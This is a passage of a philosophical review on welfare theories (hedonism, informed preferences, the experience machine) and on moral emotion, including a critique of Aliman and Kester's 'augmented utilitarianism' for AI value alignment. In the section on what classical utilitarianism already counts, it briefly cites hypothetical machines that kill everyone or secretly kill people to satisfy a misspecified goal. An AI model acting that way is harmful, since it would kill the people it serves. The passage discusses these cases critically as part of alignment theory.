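The evidence that feelings influence choice is fairly good, and if Shenhav is right, something close to psychological hedonism, Bentham's theory of motivation, is true. That would not show that pleasure is all that makes a life go well. A man may give money away because he feels good when he thinks of the people it will help, but a preference theorist can still say that his gift succeeds only if it helps them. Also, Shenhav is describing expected feelings, which can differ from the ones people later have.

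Shenhav's hypothesis could even make a hedonist's calculations harder. Most models of choice assume that the brain converts everything to a common scale before comparing options, but he suggests that it may not need to. Hunger and embarrassment could each push a person towards different actions without the brain working out how much hunger equals a given amount of embarrassment. The person's choices would then be a poor guide to how unpleasant each feeling is, and a hedonist who wanted to add the feelings up would need another way to put them on one scale.

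Berridge's findings are also a problem for preference theorists, who have to decide whether "wanting" is a preference. If a compulsive gambler's urge to place the next bet counts as one, then placing it is good for him in at least one way, even though he neither enjoys it nor thinks it worthwhile. Berridge distinguishes such urges from what he calls cognitive desires, which are for goals that a person has in mind and expects to like. A preference theorist could count only cognitive desires, but then she could not infer a person's welfare from his behaviour.

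Rutledge and colleagues give an example in which happiness and preferences diverge in another way. By their equation, passengers whose flight is an hour late should be happier on balance if the airline first warns them of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay. If each hour lost counts like losing €1, then with the weights from the repeat experiment, the warning lowers happiness by 0.06 × 3 = 0.18, and the news that the delay is only one hour raises it by 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. If the airline waits long enough between the two announcements, the worry could outweigh the relief. Even if it doesn't, the passengers still arrive an hour late, so those who wanted only to get there on time gain nothing from the warning.

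## Do facts about moral emotion count against classical utilitarianism?

People have feelings about what others do as well as about what they might get themselves. The frightened traveller's brother, for example, is indignant that she turned back at the gate. For a classical utilitarian, his indignation counts only as a small pain of his own. Some critics think this makes the theory a poor fit for the science of moral judgement. The psychologist Joshua Greene draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same science.

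### A utility function that includes the judge

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, make the critics' case as part of a proposal for artificial intelligence, which they call augmented utilitarianism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that maximises a utility function will respect people's moral intuitions only if the function is a good model of those intuitions.
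2. Affect enters every moral judgement.
3. People who judge an act consider who did it, what he did and whom he did it to, as well as the outcome.
4. A function U(s′), which depends only on the resulting state of the world s′, leaves these things out.
5. The machine therefore needs a function Uₓ(s, a, s′), which depends on the evaluator x, the starting state s, the act a and the resulting state s′.

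The first step comes from a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control, that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Aliman and Kester imagine an attacker who looks for cases where the machine's score differs from most people's judgement. If the machine's utility function omits something people care about, the attacker will easily find such cases.

They rely on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion for the second step. They claim only that affect is always present, and accept that a moral judgement need not involve a particular emotion such as disgust.

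The third step draws on the theory of dyadic morality, by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to this theory, people condemn an act to the extent that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, meaning the one acted on. A man who kicks a puppy fits this description better than a toddler who kicks a wall. Condemnation depends on perceived harm, negative feeling and the violation of a norm. Schein and Gray found that people who are quick to call an act immoral are also quick to call it harmful. This suggests that the two judgements are closely linked, but it doesn't show which comes first. Since culture affects what people see as harmful, the theory can explain why they disagree about what is immoral.

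Aliman and Kester write the evaluator's score as

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ)).

Suppose a woman hears that a doctor lied to comfort a dying man. The starting state s is the man asking whether he will recover, a is the lie, and s′ is the man feeling calmer. Bₓ stands for her bodily sensations, Pₓ for her past experience (perhaps her father's last illness), and Eₓ for what she currently sees and hears. The function mₓ takes all of this and gives her resulting mental state, such as sympathy mixed with unease, and vₓ converts that state into a number. Aliman and Kester don't specify vₓ, except that she chooses it and it should have a scientific basis.

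### A robot beside the track

Suppose a runaway tram is about to kill five workers. A robot can do nothing, switch the tram to a siding where it will kill a sixth worker, or push the sixth worker in front of it, which will kill him and stop the tram. Each death reduces total happiness by 40 units, and nobody else's happiness changes.

| Option | U(s′), the change in total happiness | Uₓ(s, a, s′), one evaluator's score |
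|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −200 | −60 |
| Switch the tram | −40 | −30 |
| Push the worker | −40 | −90 |

U(s′) ranks switching and pushing equally, and both above doing nothing. The evaluator finds the push appalling and ranks it last.

But leaving out s and a doesn't cause this difference. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that when philosophers rank states of affairs, they are usually ranking whole histories of the world. A history includes the push, so a function of histories could give a history with the push a lower score. The classical function doesn't, because it counts only pleasure and pain.

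The argument also doesn't show that the function needs x. Even if affect enters every judgement, everybody might find the same acts appalling, and a function without x would then predict all their judgements. The x matters only if evaluators differ. Few people would want a machine to copy some of those differences, such as a harsher verdict from someone who is hungry.

Nobody could score every possible event in this way, so Aliman and Kester suggest an approximation:

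U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ).

Each Cᵢ is a measurable feature of the event, or a cluster of related features. Person n chooses a curve fᵢⁿ that converts the feature into a score, and divides a total weight of 1 among the features. Suppose there are two features, saving lives (0 for doing nothing, 1 for the other options) and restraint (0 for pushing, 1 for the other options). Mia gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while Omar gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

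| Option | Mia | Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Switch the tram | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Push the worker | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

If the siding were blocked, the robot would push the worker, although Omar thinks this is worse than doing nothing. This version omits the evaluator's mental state mₓ, which now affects the result only through the weights and curves people choose, unless they also include a measure of affect among the features.

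### What classical utilitarianism already counts

Aliman and Kester describe machines that pursue a stated goal in a horrifying way. In one example, a machine told to make all people flourish kills everyone, since nobody is then failing to flourish. The fault lies in the goal, which concerns the proportion of people who flourish. A classical utilitarian function adds up happiness instead, and there is none when nobody is alive. In another example, the machine secretly kills people until the few who remain all flourish. A classical utilitarian would object to that too, unless the survivors and their descendants gained more happiness than the killings destroyed.

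Classical utilitarianism also counts the distress of people who disapprove. Pushing the worker saves 160 units of happiness compared with doing nothing. If a million people heard about the push and each lost 0.001 units, their distress would total 1,000 units, and the robot should do nothing. But if nobody found out, there would be no distress to count. Under augmented utilitarianism, evaluators can condemn the secret push in advance, which lowers its score whether or not the push would later upset anyone.

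The dispute is about whether an evaluator's emotional reaction should have authority beyond the unpleasantness she feels. Evidence that emotion influences people's moral judgments doesn't settle this.

### The repugnant conclusion

Aliman and Kester also argue from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A hypothetical population A has 10 billion people with excellent lives, and population Z has 10,000 billion people with lives barely worth living. If welfare is 90 per person in A and 0.1 per person in Z, the totals are 900 billion and 1,000 billion, so maximising total welfare means choosing Z over A. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this implication the repugnant conclusion.

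Avoiding it is surprisingly difficult. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, sets out a version of a paradox of Parfit's, and the following numbers illustrate it:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 |
| C | 1,010 people at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

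B seems better than A, because the original ten are happier and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, perfect equality and a higher average. It follows that C is better than A. But most people think A is better than C, so one of these judgements must be wrong.

In 2000, Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy all of a similar set of plausible conditions. Other theorems rely on weaker conditions that are harder to reject.

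Classical utilitarianism ranks populations consistently, though many people dislike the ranking. People sometimes treat these theorems as proof that the theory is inconsistent, but as Greaves points out, ranking populations by total welfare satisfies every condition in the theorems except the one that rules out the repugnant conclusion.

The alternatives also have unwelcome implications. For example, suppose a theory ranks populations by average welfare, and ten people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding a hundred people at 50 lowers it to about 55. The theory therefore ranks adding the one person higher, even though that person's life is worse than nothing.

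### Can an evaluator escape the theorem?

In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they rule out a workable utility function for machines. They argue that people who rank populations leave their own mental states out of the function, then call the result "repugnant", a word that expresses how they feel about it. A function that included those feelings would give Z a low score.

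In their example, which reverses the usual comparison, someone who already lives in a world like Z might find a move to A repugnant because nearly everyone would first have to die out or be killed. But the theorems compare populations assuming that other things are equal, which they aren't if the move involves genocide, so the example doesn't test the theorems' conditions.

We can test this escape by considering one evaluator on one morning, with the starting state held fixed. She considers A, B and C, and converts the mental state each produces in her into a number. Three numbers always have an order, so she can't rank C above B, B above A and A above C. Whatever she feels, her ranking violates at least one of the principles behind the paradox, though another evaluator may violate a different one.

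Her feelings might change between comparisons, so that she accepts each of the three judgements at a different time. A machine that followed her judgements would then replace A with B, B with C and C with A, much like the gambler whose regrets make her choices cycle. So Aliman and Kester are right that the theorems do not prevent a society from choosing a function. But the theorems do not prevent it from choosing the classical utilitarian function either, and neither function can satisfy all the conditions.

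They could reply that their function describes only what a society wants its machines to do, not which population is better. Arrhenius argues that this would not help, because similar paradoxes arise for theories about which action is right, even if "better than" is not transitive. Greaves also objects to theories on which the better of two outcomes depends on which one is actual, and a function that depends on the starting state could easily have that feature.

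Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, suggests that vagueness about value may let us avoid some of the theorems or make them less troubling. To avoid such theorems, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley proposed building uncertainty into a machine's utility function so that it need not rank every pair of outcomes.

### Prejudice and disagreement

An accurate model of people's intuitions can reproduce their prejudices. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 90 feel disgust at a marriage between members of two religions and each score it −1, while the other ten each score it +5. The total is −40, so a machine that followed the scores would discourage the marriage. A classical utilitarian might easily conclude that the couple's happiness over several decades outweighs their neighbours' disgust.

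Aliman and Kester offer partial replies. A society can impose laws as constraints on the function and check whether the machine's actions improve well-being. They also suggest making well-being the overall goal, and hope that people who are doing well will come to have more similar moral intuitions. These safeguards would probably help, but they work by correcting intuitions with a separate standard. If that standard is people's well-being, the proposal moves back towards Bentham's view. If it is people's satisfaction with the machine, it may not correct the intuitions of the town's majority, who may be perfectly satisfied.

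Evaluators also disagree and change their minds. Aliman and Kester propose revising the function at regular intervals, as a democracy holds regular elections. People need to agree on which features to measure, how to combine their scores and how to judge the results, but they can choose different weights. This is a reasonable way for people who disagree to make decisions, but it doesn't show that their decisions will be right.

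In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) say that their framework describes morality rather than prescribing it. They call it an "empty structured scaffold", which users fill in with their own moral views. They also assume that any moral view could be wrong, which is another reason to make the utility function easy to update.

This answers the charge that Aliman and Kester confuse what people feel with what is right, but it means the framework can't refute classical utilitarianism, which is a theory of what is right. At most, it could show that people would object to what a machine following the theory does. Aliman and Kester still advise against classical utilitarian functions in high-stakes uses, citing the impossibility theorems as a formal inconsistency. Ranking by total welfare is consistent, so people's dislike of its conclusions would be a better reason to cite.

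### Trying out the future

Aliman and Kester hope to improve people's judgements as well as record them. People often mispredict how future events will feel, so they propose letting evaluators experience simulations of those events in virtual or augmented reality, which may also increase empathy. Researchers would measure each viewer's instant utility throughout and compute

U_sim(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt,

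where Iₙ(t) is the valence of viewer n's feelings at time t. This is the total utility of Kahneman and colleagues without the adjustment v, but it covers the experience of watching the event.

A simulation could correct some mistakes. Residents who heard a recording of the traffic planned for their street would have a better idea of the noise than residents who read a decibel figure. But a simulation can be pleasant even if the event it shows is bad. If a two-minute film of a cruel prank amuses a viewer at +3 per minute, it scores +6, while a ten-minute film of a successful but bloody operation at −2 per minute scores −20. The score also depends on how long the film lasts.

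Simulations can also introduce errors. Someone who wears a blindfold for ten minutes learns what it is like to become blind suddenly, not to have been blind for years. Arielle Silverman and colleagues found that people who had briefly simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently. Aliman and Kester have not tested their method experimentally. A good test would compare viewers' forecasts with reports from people who later live through the event.

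### When emotion is a reason for doubt

Greene's argument starts from dilemmas like the tram case. Most people think it acceptable to divert a tram so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. From 2001, Greene and colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing, with "impersonal" ones, such as diverting. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones, and people who approved the harm in personal dilemmas took longer to answer than people who rejected it.

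Greene explained this with a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional reaction leads people to judge that they shouldn't push, while slower reasoning about consequences leads them to judge that they should save the five. Philosophers call the first kind of judgement deontological, because it implies that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome.

He then argued that the reaction to pushing is poor evidence against utilitarianism, because it seems to depend on whether the agent uses his own muscles, which few people would defend as morally important. In later work, he argued that gut reactions are trustworthy mainly for problems on which evolution, culture or personal experience could have trained them. Nobody has had practice at choosing between populations of 10 billion and 10,000 billion. Greaves notes that some philosophers dismiss the intuition against the repugnant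 conclusion as a product of bias, which likely arises because nobody can picture such numbers.

Aliman and Kester think a machine should reproduce reactions that Greene thinks people should sometimes disregard. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider how similar doubts about moral beliefs, based on their evolutionary origins, affect technical methods for aligning machines with human values. They favour a parliamentary approach, which gives weight to several moral views instead of relying on one.

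In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the neuroscience adds little to Greene's argument. The claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, and anyone who accepts it has a reason to distrust the reaction to pushing, whether it comes from emotion or reasoning. This objection seems right, although psychology can still help identify what people are reacting to.

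### Patients and dilemmas

In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that Damasio studied. The patients were more willing than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain to approve a personal harm that would save more lives. They differed only when the choice was difficult, and they rejected plainly selfish harms like everyone else did.

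This is good evidence that the area contributes to people's reluctance to cause harm, but six patients is a small group, and they may have felt less distress at the thought of killing someone rather than reasoned more about consequences. In another study that year, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that similar patients were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money. Rejecting an offer left them with nothing, so their choices look more like anger than calculation.

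In *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, Christensen and Gomila (2026) review evidence against a sharp division between emotion and reasoning. When researchers reanalysed the early data in 2009 without the badly designed dilemmas, the difference between personal and impersonal cases disappeared. In 2014, Christensen, Gomila and colleagues wrote new dilemmas that also varied whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and whether the agent benefited. In both personal and impersonal dilemmas, people answered quickly when they strongly approved or disapproved, and slowly when they were torn. Slow answers may therefore be a sign of conflict instead of reasoning about consequences.

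People still opposed the harm more when a dilemma was more emotionally arousing. But in 2012 Giuseppe Ugazio and colleagues found that inducing disgust made people less willing to approve harm, while inducing anger made them more willing. If emotion can push judgements in either direction, its presence can't discredit only the judgements that conflict with utilitarianism.

Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, found a more direct link between feeling and concern for outcomes. Ordinary dilemmas make people choose between avoiding harm and producing the best outcome, so a single answer can't show how much they care about each. Reynolds and Conway used a method called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm does not produce the best outcome. In its usual form, a person follows the outcomes with probability U, and otherwise rejects the harm with probability D.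 In a dilemma where harm produces the best outcome, she rejects it with probability

(1 − U) × D.

Someone with a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 rejects the harm 42 per cent of the time. Someone who cares more about both might have a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.84, which also gives 42 per cent, so the two would look the same in ordinary dilemmas.

In two studies with 558 participants, people who found it more upsetting to witness suffering scored higher on both the tendency to reject harm and the tendency to seek good outcomes. The two effects cancelled out in their ordinary answers, which is why earlier research had missed them. Empathic concern was related only to rejecting harm. So the two tendencies seem to involve partly different processes, but the wish to produce good outcomes has an emotional side too. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that distress at suffering makes people care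 about outcomes.

Approving of a push is also a poor measure of utilitarianism in general. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who approve of such sacrifices are not especially concerned about the good of all. For example, they are not more willing to help distant strangers. A classical utilitarian must care about the good of all as well as be willing to cause harm.

### Feelings as information

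The philosopher Peter Railton defended moral feelings in 2014 by arguing that affect is part of a learning system. As people discover what tends to go well or badly, their feelings adjust, so a feeling can carry information that they can't yet put into words. An experienced nurse, for example, may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong.

In real life, somebody willing to throw a bystander under a tram is probably dangerous, and probably wrong to be confident that it will work. People may find it hard to set this knowledge aside when a philosopher tells them that the push is certain to succeed. Railton thought this could explain the reaction to pushing better than a crude aversion to muscular force. He reported that most of his students rejected pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a tram, but that most approved pushing a man onto a suicide bomber to save the other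 people on a bus.

These were informal polls, and the two cases differ in many ways. Feelings can also mislead, since someone who grows up among people who despise another religion may feel disgust at its members without having learned anything true about them. Whether a feeling is informative depends on the experience that shaped it and on whether it changes when the facts do. If a daughter is uneasy about her father's nursing home, she can check whether he is eating and whether the staff answer his bell. If they are neglecting him, her unease has led her to suffering that a classical utilitarian would count. The disgusted neighbours could also check whether the marriage harms anyone. If it doesn't and they still object, they need a moral argument that it is wrong for some other reason, and the strength of their disgust doesn't provide one.

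## Does welfare consist in feeling good, in getting what one wants, or in both?

A classical utilitarian who counts the neighbours' disgust only as a small pain assumes hedonism about welfare. On a preference theory, stopping the marriage is good for any neighbour who wants it stopped, whether or not he feels better afterwards. Utilitarians have to choose between these views, or combine them, before they can add up welfare.

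### Sidgwick's argument for pleasure

Henry Sidgwick argued for hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by ruling out the alternatives. He thought nobody would try to create beauty that no conscious being could ever see, and concluded that anything good in itself must involve consciousness. That leaves pleasant experience, and perhaps relations between a mind and the world, such as knowing the truth. Sidgwick accepted that people seek knowledge and virtue for their own sake. But he thought that when people "sit down in a cool hour" and ask why knowledge and virtue matter, they can justify these pursuits only by the happiness that results for someone.

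He added that people admire knowledge and art roughly in proportion to the happiness these produce. He could also explain why people don't think of them as mere means to happiness. Someone who aims only at her own pleasure tends to get less of it, so a hedonist has good reason to encourage a love of knowledge for its own sake.

Sidgwick admitted that many cultivated people disagreed with him. The pattern he noticed could also arise if knowledge were both good in itself and usually useful. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended his hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), although Singer had held a preference theory for most of his career. They devote much of their defence to explaining why people's judgements about particular cases seem to favour other goods.

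### Harsanyi's informed preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, thought hedonism depended on an outdated psychology, because people want things besides pleasure. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that "the ultimate criterion" of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

People can want things by mistake, so Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. A woman allergic to prawns who orders a curry without knowing it contains them has only a manifest preference for it. Harsanyi also left preferences based on sadism, envy and malice out of the social total. He argued that utilitarians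 start from goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't require helping him to hurt another. That may be right, but it doesn't follow that a sadist gains nothing when he gets his way.

A preference theory can also explain what very different goods have in common. On this view, friendship, knowledge and a tidy garden are all good for a person because she wants them, whereas a theory that simply lists goods has to explain why these belong on the list. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes this argument and also describes the case of Stoicus. He has no sensory pleasures but is satisfied with his life, and it seems to go well. A hedonist can reply that being pleased with one's life is itself a pleasure, but this partly gives up the idea that pleasure is a sensation.

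### Desires that never touch a life

Derek Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for preference theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she is later cured without his knowledge. A simple preference theory implies that her cure makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

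A preference theorist can count only desires about the person's own life, but must then say which desires those are. Suppose a mother's son emigrates and prospers without her knowledge. If she wanted only that he do well, her desire was about his life, and his success doesn't make her better off. If she wanted to be a mother who gave her son a good start, her desire was partly about her own life, and its fulfilment does make her better off. It seems odd that one of two mothers who behaved identically could be better off just because her desire was of the second kind.

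Parfit also imagines offering someone an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will always supply one, though it will give her no pleasure. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that he has improved her life. Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which are about how a large part of one's life, or all of it, goes. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the injections don't improve her life.

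### Would you plug in?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a case that separates pleasure from everything else people want. "Superduper neuropsychologists" can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives this way. He thought they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

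As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, people's refusal to plug into the machine doesn't prove that hedonism is false, because people may care about something that isn't good for them. The argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation: people refuse because contact with reality matters to them, and it matters because it is valuable. A better explanation of the refusals would therefore weaken the argument.

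*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) proposed status quo bias, a tendency to prefer what one already has. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates the bias with experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar. Random allocation should leave about half the students with the item they like less, but only about 10 per cent accepted a free swap.

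De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. Weijers later asked people about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he has had nearly all his best experiences. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

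| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, for oneself | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, really in a maximum security prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, really a millionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| For Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| For Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |

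De Brigard concluded that people's refusals are not evidence that they value contact with reality. But his groups were small, as *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) points out. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to leave for an unknown life. That was about 13 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. Rowland also objects that the reversed question does not remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

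Boris's case is better in this respect, because he has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. The share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in his case than in Nozick's original. Weijers developed the case in steps. Removing distractions from the wording raised the share by 16 points, choosing for a stranger by 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds by another 12. So even if choosing for a stranger works entirely by reducing status quo bias, the bias explains only about 24 of the 40 points.

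Rowland argues that people who choose the machine for Boris may still value reality, but less than a great deal of pleasure. Suppose a life in the machine contains 100 units of pleasure and a real life 60, and contact with reality is worth another 20. The machine life is then better, with a total of 100 against 80. If both lives contain 60 units of pleasure, the real life is better by 20. This would explain, as status quo bias would not, why 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose the real life for Boris.

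Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But only one of the 73 said, when explaining the choice, that it made no difference, and people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two answers. A more serious problem is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality, so someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life, in case she is wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also suggest that people prefer the real life in such comparisons because it does some good for others, which makes it morally better but not better for the person who lives it. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on others, but that may be hard to do.

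People may also value reality because of who is in it. In new surveys, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. When a different group of 101 people read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. Weijers suggests that some of what looked like status quo bias may be attachment to existing relationships. That explanation does little to help hedonists, since people who stay for their real families, and would not settle for convincing copies, want more than pleasant experience. But a world without one's family is also less pleasant, so the result doesn't show whether people wanted real relationships or pleasant experience.

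The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found 29 per cent of participants willing to use an experience machine, but 53 per cent willing to take a pill with similar effects on their feelings. The pill would leave people in contact with the world, so someone who took it could still value reality. When Inglis asked participants about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides pure pleasure, only 5.3 per cent called it good. The answers may reflect moral views about everyone's future more than views about individual welfare.

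Philosophers are more likely than other people to refuse to enter the experience machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter it and 13 per cent would. But Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers answered different versions of the thought experiment only slightly more consistently than other people did. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of others gave reasons that were irrelevant or that the thought experiment rules out, such as that a girlfriend would be sad.

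Status quo bias therefore makes the original refusals weak evidence against hedonism, but it gives no reason to accept hedonism. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, offers risk aversion as another explanation, which is plausible for a choice that can't be undone. But risk aversion doesn't explain why people prefer reality for Boris when they know that the machine is safe and both lives are equally happy. The machine doesn't clearly support preference theories either, since they imply that the minority who want to enter it would have better lives inside.

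### Getting used to less

People who have little often come to want little. The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation may learn to be content with small mercies. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, though the widows were very unlikely to have been that much healthier.

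Suppose a girl grows up where women can't study. She wants three modest things and gets all of them. With an education, she would have wanted ten things and got seven of them. If welfare is the proportion of desires satisfied, the education would make her worse off. If it is the number satisfied, the education would make her better off, but so would an addictive drug that gave her a new craving every day, as long as she could always satisfy it.

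Harsanyi would ask what she would want if she were fully informed. That helps, but a fully informed woman might want a library, which would be no use to a girl who can't read. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking instead what her informed self would want her to want in her actual position. This gives more sensible advice, though it makes her good depend on someone very different from her.

Feelings adapt too, as the moods of the dialysis patients suggested. If the girl would feel just as good with or without an education, a hedonist has to say that missing it did her no harm. Unlike a preference theorist, the hedonist can't appeal to better-informed feelings, because pleasures can't be mistaken. The hedonist can reply that people often adapt only partly, and that we should compare the girl's feelings with how she would feel if she were educated, not with how other people expect her to feel.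 Sen's survey doesn't show whether the widows felt well or thought their suffering too ordinary to mention.

Adaptation can be good. A violinist who loses a finger and learns to love conducting has probably made her life better. Elster distinguished deliberate changes like hers from those that happen without a person noticing. This distinction helps explain why the girl's contentment is more troubling, but it depends on how a desire arose, which neither pleasure nor satisfaction measures.

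### What makes an experience pleasant?

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. On the older view, it is a distinct feeling, or a quality that all pleasant experiences share. Parfit doubted this because quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy don't seem to have any feeling in common. A defender can reply that pleasantness is like loudness, which is a dimension on which very different sounds vary rather than a separate sound.

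Chris Heathwood defended the main alternative in two papers of 2006 and 2007. On his account, an experience is a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while having it. Taking a hot bath and watching a tragedy are both pleasant, even if they don't feel alike, because people want each experience while it lasts. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but aren't bothered by it. This gives the account some support, because it suggests that pain is unpleasant because of something besides the sensation.

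One objection is that Heathwood has the order backwards, since people seem to want a hot bath to continue because it is pleasant. Another is that someone curious might want to taste a strange bitter drink for the sake of the experience without finding it pleasant. Berridge's separation of wanting from liking is less of a problem, because Heathwood means a desire for an experience the person is already having, while a craving is usually for something still to come. Kahneman once described instant utility in similar terms, as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt her current experience.

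If Heathwood is right, every pleasure is a satisfied desire, so a hedonist is in effect a preference theorist who counts only desires about present experience. Hedonists and other preference theorists then disagree only about whether satisfying desires for other things, such as the stranger's cure, also adds to a person's welfare.

Heathwood argued that even this disagreement can disappear. Suppose a desire theory counts a desire as satisfied only if the person believes she has what she wants, so that the unknown cure does nothing for Parfit. Suppose also that hedonism counts being pleased that something is so, and that a person is pleased about it when she wants it and believes she has it. The two theories then count the same things. But the desire theorist must then accept that a woman in the experience machine who believes she has written a great novel gains as much as if she really had.

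### Authentic happiness and emotional condition

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner tried to make welfare depend on both a person's feelings and the facts of her life. In his view, a person is happy when she experiences her life as satisfying and judges that it meets her own standards. Her happiness counts as welfare only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. A woman who is happy because she believes her unfaithful partner loves her is not well informed. If she learns the truth, Sumner leaves it to her to decide whether those years were worth less to her than she had thought or were still good.

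Sumner's requirement of autonomy gives him a reason to distrust the contentment of the girl who never went to school, if her upbringing kept her from questioning it. His theory is less clear about the man with two toasters. The shock hurts him but doesn't change his judgement of his life, so Sumner needs a way to weigh the feeling against the judgement.

Daniel Haybron gives feeling a larger role, though not in the way Sidgwick does. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), he describes happiness as a person's overall emotional condition, which includes how cheerful, engaged and at ease she is and how readily she falls into a good or bad mood. Months of stress affect this condition much more than the taste of a biscuit does. A graph of her instant utility would show her readiness to become anxious only when she actually became anxious. Haybron thinks happiness is a large part of welfare because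 a person does well when her life suits her emotional nature.

In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) combines feelings and desires differently. He imagines violinists playing at a party, too absorbed to notice whether anyone is listening. One expects to be ignored and would be thrilled to have an audience. Another takes an audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both prefer an attentive audience, but having one seems to benefit only the first, and lacking one seems to harm only the second.

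A ranking of outcomes can't show this difference, because both women rank them in the same order. Pallies explains the difference by what each woman is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in. On his view, an attentive audience is itself good for the first violinist, beyond any pleasure she feels, so he is not a hedonist. The example is persuasive about the difference between benefit and harm. But Parfit would presumably also have taken pleasure in the stranger's recovery if he had known of it, so the view seems to imply that her cure was good for him even though he never learned of it.

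### Four kinds of subjective welfare

What a person "wants" can be a craving, a judgement or simply what she picks. Pleasure is distinct from all three, so a theory that bases welfare on a person's own point of view might count any of four things. All four can differ in someone who has just given up smoking.

| Kind | What it is | The former smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic state | A pleasant or unpleasant experience | Feels relief if he smokes |
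| Felt desire | An attraction or aversion that he feels | Craves a cigarette and can't stop thinking about it |
| Belief-like preference | A judgement about what is better | Thinks his life is better without smoking |
| Choice-based preference | What he chooses or would choose | Buys a packet |

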